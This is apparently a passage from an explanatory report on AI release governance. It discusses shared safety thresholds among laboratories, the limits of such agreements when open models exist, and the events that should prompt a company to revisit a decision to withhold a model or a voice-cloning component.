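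Developers could instead agree on limits that apply to all of them. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by leading laboratories, combined with government measures. In a later post, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. It proposed that developers should show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, but did not specify the exact thresholds.

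An agreement among closed developers would do little about open substitutes. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary review of advanced models did not yet cover open ones. For voice cloning, even an agreement that included every large company would not be enough, because university researchers can also build good voice-cloning systems. Shared limits are more promising for the largest language models, which few organisations can afford to train.

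### When to review a decision to withhold

A company can release a withheld model later, but it cannot recall weights that people have copied. Commey therefore includes a one-time penalty for lasting losses when assessing open release. Closed access can also cause lasting losses, for example if someone breaks into the provider's systems. But a provider can usually repair its safeguards or cut users off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

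This difference justifies asking for stronger evidence before publishing weights than before keeping them private for a few more months, but a developer that keeps them private indefinitely still needs to check whether the original reason still applies.

Developers' rules already require some reviews. Meta must update its framework at least once a year. It must also update its published risk report on a model after a major incident, or when the model moves from closed to open release, if the change materially affects its earlier assessment. Adding speech can require a new report if it makes the model significantly more capable in an area of serious risk. OpenAI's rules can require a new assessment when the company publishes a model's weights, lets customers fine-tune a model or adds an important feature.

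These rules would help when a company considers publishing a voice encoder. The encoder only turns a recording into numbers and would look harmless if tested alone, so the company needs to test it together with the already public model.

Most of these reviews begin when the company changes its own model or plans a release. For a withheld component, outside events can matter just as much. The following events would be sensible reasons for a review:

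| Event | What the company should ask |
|---|---|
| An open model matches the component on the same test | Which people would still gain something from a release? |
| Somebody leaks the component or restores the missing function | Is the restored version good enough to misuse, and how many people can use it? |
| Investigators link a similar open model to real crimes | Would publishing the component make those crimes easier or more common? |
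| Banks or telephone companies introduce better protection | Does the protection work against this component? |
| The component becomes much better, faster or cheaper | Do the original tests still describe the risk? |
| Six months pass without a review | Does the original reason for withholding still apply? |

The company should treat these events as reasons to investigate, since some might justify tighter restrictions. Commey recommends estimating how long each group would otherwise wait for a substitute, how much a release would add to that group's abilities over a stated period, and how many people would gain access for the first time.

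Setting a date in advance makes it harder to leave a temporary restriction in place by default. Six months is only a suggestion, and a shorter interval would suit fields where open models catch up quickly. But a deadline alone does not provide evidence, whether it is six months or the two weeks Z.ai allowed itself for GLM-5.3. If a review is inconclusive, the company could give more people hosted access and monitor how they use the model before deciding whether to publish the weights.
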